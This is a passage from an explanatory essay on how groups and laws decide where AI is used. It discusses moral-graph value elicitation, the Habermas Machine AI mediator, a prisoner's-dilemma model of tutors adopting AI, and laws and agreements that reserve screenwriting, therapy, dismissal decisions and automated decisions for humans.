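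GPT-4 used these answers to write a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to when making a choice based on that value. The card was meant to leave out anything that mattered only as a means to something else. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied with it, and 97 per cent ended up with a card.

GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three and judged whether the character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it with something else that matters. Where most people agreed that the character had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards, labelled with the situation it applied to. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They found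 the leading values with PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more.

At the care home, Edith's card might be about letting people talk without feeling like a burden, and Rosa's about noticing the fear behind a small request. If most people thought that someone who moved from Edith's value to Rosa's had learned something, Rosa's would rank higher for conversations at night, though Edith's might still rank higher at lunch.

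In the American study, 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had been ranked fairly. The method may also give more weight to experience. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. However, it appeared in only about 13 of 60 conversations, which is little evidence that the method identifies expertise in general.

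Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph contained only one small cycle, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 100 arrows among 85 values leave most of the 3,570 possible pairs uncompared. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change look like progress. The researchers could have tested whether readers were judging the values or the storytelling by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and that some conflicts are about power and have no wiser value to resolve them. Rosa's dispute with the home over the second night post may be one of these.

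Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others have since widened their aim. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals conflict with theirs, so institutions have to change along with the systems. If the home's owners only want to save a salary, a speaker that follows their instructions perfectly won't help Edith much. The paper sets out a research programme rather than a method that a committee could use now.

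### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Botvinick, Summerfield and colleagues (2024) used an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Members of a group first write down their opinions on a question. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

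Tessler and colleagues tested the AI mediator on 5,734 UK residents in 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). About 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also found that groups were less divided after AI mediation, but not after sharing opinions alone.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than that. Rosa might welcome this if she were alone in believing that residents are owed a person, though Martin could fairly ask why her view should count for more than his.

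Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may undermine deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. A group may need to learn exactly where it disagrees, which is hard if the mediator keeps looking for a statement that nobody objects to.

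Using AI to mediate a decision about AI can also deter sceptics from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. If the home used an AI mediator, the strongest opponents of the speaker might stay away, and the discussion would then overstate how much the residents and staff agree. A human chair is the safer choice for this decision because of that risk.

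The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but people still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore goes further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Rosa's representative could argue with Edith's while Rosa was at work. But Rosa would then miss hearing Edith explain why the speaker is a poor listener, and might never change her mind about how well the speaker serves residents.

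### Whether people agree on more than the wording

Suppose a tactful chair persuades all three to sign the sentence "Every resident deserves a caring response at night." They would still hold different opinions about what that requires. Rosa thinks a caring response means that somebody comes, Edith thinks it means a quick answer, and Martin thinks it means anything that calms his mother.

In a similar example from Klingefjord and colleagues, three people all say they value honesty, but one may mean matching claims to the evidence, another choosing words that others won't misunderstand, and the third saying what feels true even when it is hard. Values cards bring out such differences. The researchers contrast the cards with an earlier exercise in which members of the public supported statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which are hard to disagree with or put into practice.

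The committee can test its own sentence by applying it to particular cases, with each member answering privately before they compare notes.

| A resident wakes and... | Rosa | Edith | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants to chat about football | The AI may answer | The AI may answer | The AI may answer |
| is frightened after a nightmare | A person must come | Let the resident choose | The AI may answer |
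| has dementia and takes the voice for her sister | A person must come | A person must come | The AI may answer if it calms her |

They can let the speaker talk about football. The sentence hid their disagreement about the other two cases, so they still have to argue about those.

The committee members don't have to agree on why the football conversation is acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a ruling without sharing the principle behind it, and he thought societies with many moral views depend on such agreements. But these agreements are hard to apply to new cases. If the company adds a camera to the speaker, the committee can't tell from its football rule whether to allow it.

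Vague wording can also be useful. Nolt mentions that an Amish district may reaffirm its ban on telephones in the home without saying how far away a shared one must be, which leaves families room to experiment. This works because the district meets again within months and can object to what families have done. If a care home signs a vague sentence and never revisits it, whoever sets up the speaker ends up deciding what it means.

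The same test would show how much the Habermas Machine achieves. Participants rated its statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but two people can find the same sentence clear yet understand it differently. The fall in division is better evidence because it concerns people's own positions rather than their approval of a text. The evidence would be stronger still if members of the same group, asked separately about a new case a month later, gave the same answer.

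## Competition, rules and protected activities

Competition can force people to give up an activity they agreed to keep human. Suppose the care home's committee settles all its cases and keeps a care worker on duty for frightened residents. Another home in the same town lets its speaker deal with everyone, cuts a night post and lowers its fees. If families choose the cheaper home, the first one may have to copy it, even though its staff and residents would rather not.

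### Why it is costly to refuse alone

Ana and Clara, another invented teacher, both tutor at weekends. Twenty families send them essays, and each family pays its tutor 5 units a week. Each tutor also values reading the essays herself at 30 units a week, after allowing for the time it takes. If both read the essays themselves, or both let AI write the comments, each gets ten families. But AI returns comments the same day, so if only one tutor uses it, she gets 17 families. The table gives Ana's total first.

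| | Clara reads | Clara uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reads | 80, 80 | 45, 85 |
| Ana uses AI | 85, 45 | 50, 50 |

Ana is 5 units better off using AI whatever Clara does, and the same is true for Clara. So both use it, and each ends up with 50 units instead of 80. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both would make the same choice if reading essays were worth any amount up to 35 units to them, which is the income a tutor loses by being the only one to refuse AI. Their use of AI therefore doesn't show that they care little about reading essays.

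A promise between Ana and Clara not to use AI wouldn't help much, because each would gain 5 by breaking it. A fine of 10 for using AI would be enough. Ana would then get 75 by using AI and 80 by reading if Clara reads, or 40 by using AI and 45 by reading if Clara doesn't. Tournament chess relies on a similar rule that forbids players from consulting an engine.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. If eight of the twenty families insisted on a human reader and Clara used AI, Ana would get 70 by reading and only 50 by using AI too. The danger is greatest where customers don't mind who did the work, or can't tell.

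### A trap that economists have measured

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found something similar in social media. Economists usually measure a product's value by the payment people would want for giving it up while everyone else keeps using it. In experiments with real money at stake, college students wanted payment to quit TikTok or Instagram while others stayed, so by this measure both platforms made them better off. But the students would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to quit. Once the researchers counted the harm to people without an account, the platforms made students worse off overall.

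That harm includes social exclusion. A student who quits a platform by herself misses what her friends share there, but she misses less if they quit too. In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that "large shares of active users" preferred that each platform not exist. College students may depend on their friends' habits more than most people do, so the result may not hold for other users, let alone for AI.

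A similar study of AI could recruit illustrators who use it in paid work. The researchers would ask each illustrator how much she would want to be paid to give it up for three months while her competitors kept using it, and then how much she would want, or pay, if all her competitors gave it up too. An illustrator who wanted payment in the first case but would pay in the second would be in a trap. The researchers would have to carry out some of these arrangements so that the answers had real consequences. That would be harder than with social media, because researchers can check whether an account is active but not whether an illustrator used AI at home.

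Researchers who ask illustrators whether they would pay to be rid of AI would also have to question the customers. Illustrators might pay simply because AI lowers the prices they can charge, as stagecoach owners would no doubt have paid to be rid of the railways. The illustrators' answers would show that the trade had lost something, but not that everyone would be better off without AI.

Surveys of individuals miss the value of refusing AI together because they don't usually specify whether everyone else is using it. Shao's team asked workers how much they wanted AI to do a task for them. Once Clara has switched to AI, Ana could truthfully answer "entirely", though she would rather neither of them used it. The artists who told Anthropic they needed AI to keep up with the market may be in the same position.

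### Four ways of holding a line

A rule can maintain a limit that individuals can't maintain alone. It may protect the people who do the work, the people who depend on it, or the practice itself. The table compares a union agreement and three laws.

| Rule | What it reserves for people | Whom it mainly protects | Would a nominal sign-off satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American screenwriters' agreement, 2023 and 2026 | A writer's status, pay and credit | Performer | Largely, if the writer chooses to use AI |
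| Illinois law on therapy, 2025 | Therapeutic conversations and decisions | Recipient, and the performer's job | Not for conversations; perhaps for treatment plans |
| California law on dismissal, 2026 | Confirming a decision to discipline or dismiss | Recipient | No, but a shallow check might |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | A human role in decisions with serious effects | Recipient | Not according to regulators |

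The Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, agreed terms on AI with the studios at the end of its 2023 strike. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints them. Under the terms, AI can't be a "writer" because it is not a person. If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to rewrite it, the studio must tell her that AI generated the draft and pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay. The draft can't reduce her credit. The studio can't require her to write with a program such as ChatGPT, but she may use one if the studio consents.

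These terms work like the tutors' fine, because they remove much of what a studio would save by having AI write the first draft. They do less to protect the writing itself. Under the agreement, a writer's work counts as her own when she uses AI with consent, so she could change a few lines of an AI-written script and still comply. The agreement also doesn't cover studios that merely prefer fast writers. If those writers get the jobs, others may volunteer to use AI and end up in Ana's position.

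The 2026 agreement keeps these terms and requires a studio to notify the union if it licenses scripts for payment to train a commercial AI system (WGA, 2026). The studio must also discuss the licence on request, including remuneration, "if any", so writers are not guaranteed any money. A clause unrelated to AI may do more to preserve the practice of writing. It requires studios, on some series, to employ two writers besides the person in charge for at least twenty weeks of production, or for all of production if it is shorter. Writers can learn from that work, whereas full pay for rewriting a machine's draft only gives them an income.

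**Therapy in Illinois.** Since August 2025, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* has allowed only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI to book appointments and, under certain conditions, to keep notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

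A therapist's approval doesn't make such a conversation lawful. But AI may draft a treatment plan with the therapist's "review and approval", and the Act sets no standard for the review. A therapist with twenty plans to approve in one morning could treat them much as Ana treated her ninety essays.

The Illinois Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes an official statement that adds "protecting the jobs" of therapists. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It therefore protects a licensed service rather than the wider activity of comforting people, which Rosa does every night without a licence.

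**Dismissal in California.** A California law that limits automated discipline and dismissal was enacted on 30 September 2026 and will apply from July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on an automated system alone. If they rely mainly on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output misleading, the employer may not rely on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, partly because it required notices about "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reports.

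The California bill requires more than a reviewer's signature, but a weak check might satisfy it. A June draft required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the version that passed lets the reviewer use the same data as the system, according to CDF Labor Law. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a driver for late deliveries. A manager who looks only at the delivery times will agree, but one who interviews the driver may learn that the depot keeps loading his van late.

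The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a careful review costs $300 of a manager's time and one shallow review in ten is discovered, the expected penalty for a shallow review is $50. For careful reviews to be worth the money, employers would also have to fear lawsuits or bad publicity. The law protects workers facing dismissal, though a union may waive that protection in its contract. The law does little to preserve managers' own skill in judging people.

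**Automated decisions in the EU.** Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan could be such a decision. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

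European regulators don't interpret "solely" so literally that a bank could comply by having a clerk click "approve". Their guidance calls for review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A pupil might use Article 22 to challenge a final exam grade, but a C on one of Ana's weekly essays probably isn't serious enough.

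### Whether the state should take sides

The screenwriters' agreement binds only the union's writers and the companies that signed it, while the Illinois Act also binds people who would rather talk to a machine. Many liberals think a state should not favour some ways of living over others, and Ronald Dworkin argued in 1978 that government should be as neutral as possible about what makes a life good. On this view, Illinois may ban AI therapy because it is unsafe, but not because comfort from a person is nobler. The Act's stated purpose is consistent with this view. If AI therapists proved as safe and effective as human ones, the ban would need another justification, and it might be hard to find one that didn't rest on protecting therapists' incomes or on a view about the worth of human contact.

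Defenders of such rules can reply that a rule may keep an option open rather than impose it. Ana and Clara both wanted to keep reading essays, but without the fine, either would have lost most of her pupils by doing so. The rule therefore serves their own wishes rather than an official's idea of a good life. Dworkin himself argued in 1985 that a liberal state may support the arts to preserve a rich range of possibilities for later generations.

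This reply is weaker for bans than for other measures, because a ban also removes an option. A tutor who hates reading essays would have to keep reading them, and a family that needs comments tonight would have to wait. Public money for human tutors would keep both options open. So would a right to a human on request, which is closer to Article 22. But if few people use that right, exam boards may stop training examiners, and there may eventually be no competent examiners left to request.

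A state that does nothing also favours some ways of living. If cheap AI drives out human tutors, families who wanted one lose out as surely as if the state had banned tutoring. John Rawls thought no state could affect every way of life equally, and asked only that it not aim to promote one. By that standard, a government that lets human tutoring decline is neutral, provided it didn't set out to end it. But a rule that helps people keep something they already want can also be neutral. A rule based only on the public's repugnance at AI in an occupation is much harder to defend in these terms.

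### What protection costs other people

The tutors' table leaves out the families. When both tutors switch to AI, they lose a combined 60 units a week. If same-day comments are worth more than 3 units a week to each of the twenty families, the families gain more than the tutors lose. A fine would then protect the two tutors but leave the twenty families worse off, and an agreement between the tutors would closely resemble a cartel. AI could also make tutoring cheap enough for families who have never had a tutor, and a survey of existing customers would not reach them.

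When rules reserve therapy for humans, the people who lose access to a chatbot may have no other help. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth gave about half of them a therapy chatbot for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell further in the chatbot group. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial doesn't show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist. But for someone who can't get a therapist, a waiting list is the right comparison. The Illinois Act would keep a company from offering such a chatbot as therapy. General chatbots that aren't offered as therapy seem to fall outside the Act, so some people may confide in a product that nobody designed for therapy.

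The California law is easier to justify in this respect. Checking takes employers some hours, and it may save the job of someone the system has misjudged. The screenwriters' terms may make films slightly more expensive, but few viewers lack things to watch. A strict rule needs stronger reasons when the people it shuts out have no other source of help.

Those reasons can also weaken as AI improves, so rules should come up for review. The screenwriters' agreement runs until May 2030, when both sides will have to negotiate again. The Illinois Act has no expiry date, and people on waiting lists are less organised than therapists, so there might be nobody pressing for a change. The legislature could let people who have waited three months for a therapist use a supervised AI service, and compare their outcomes with those of others still waiting.
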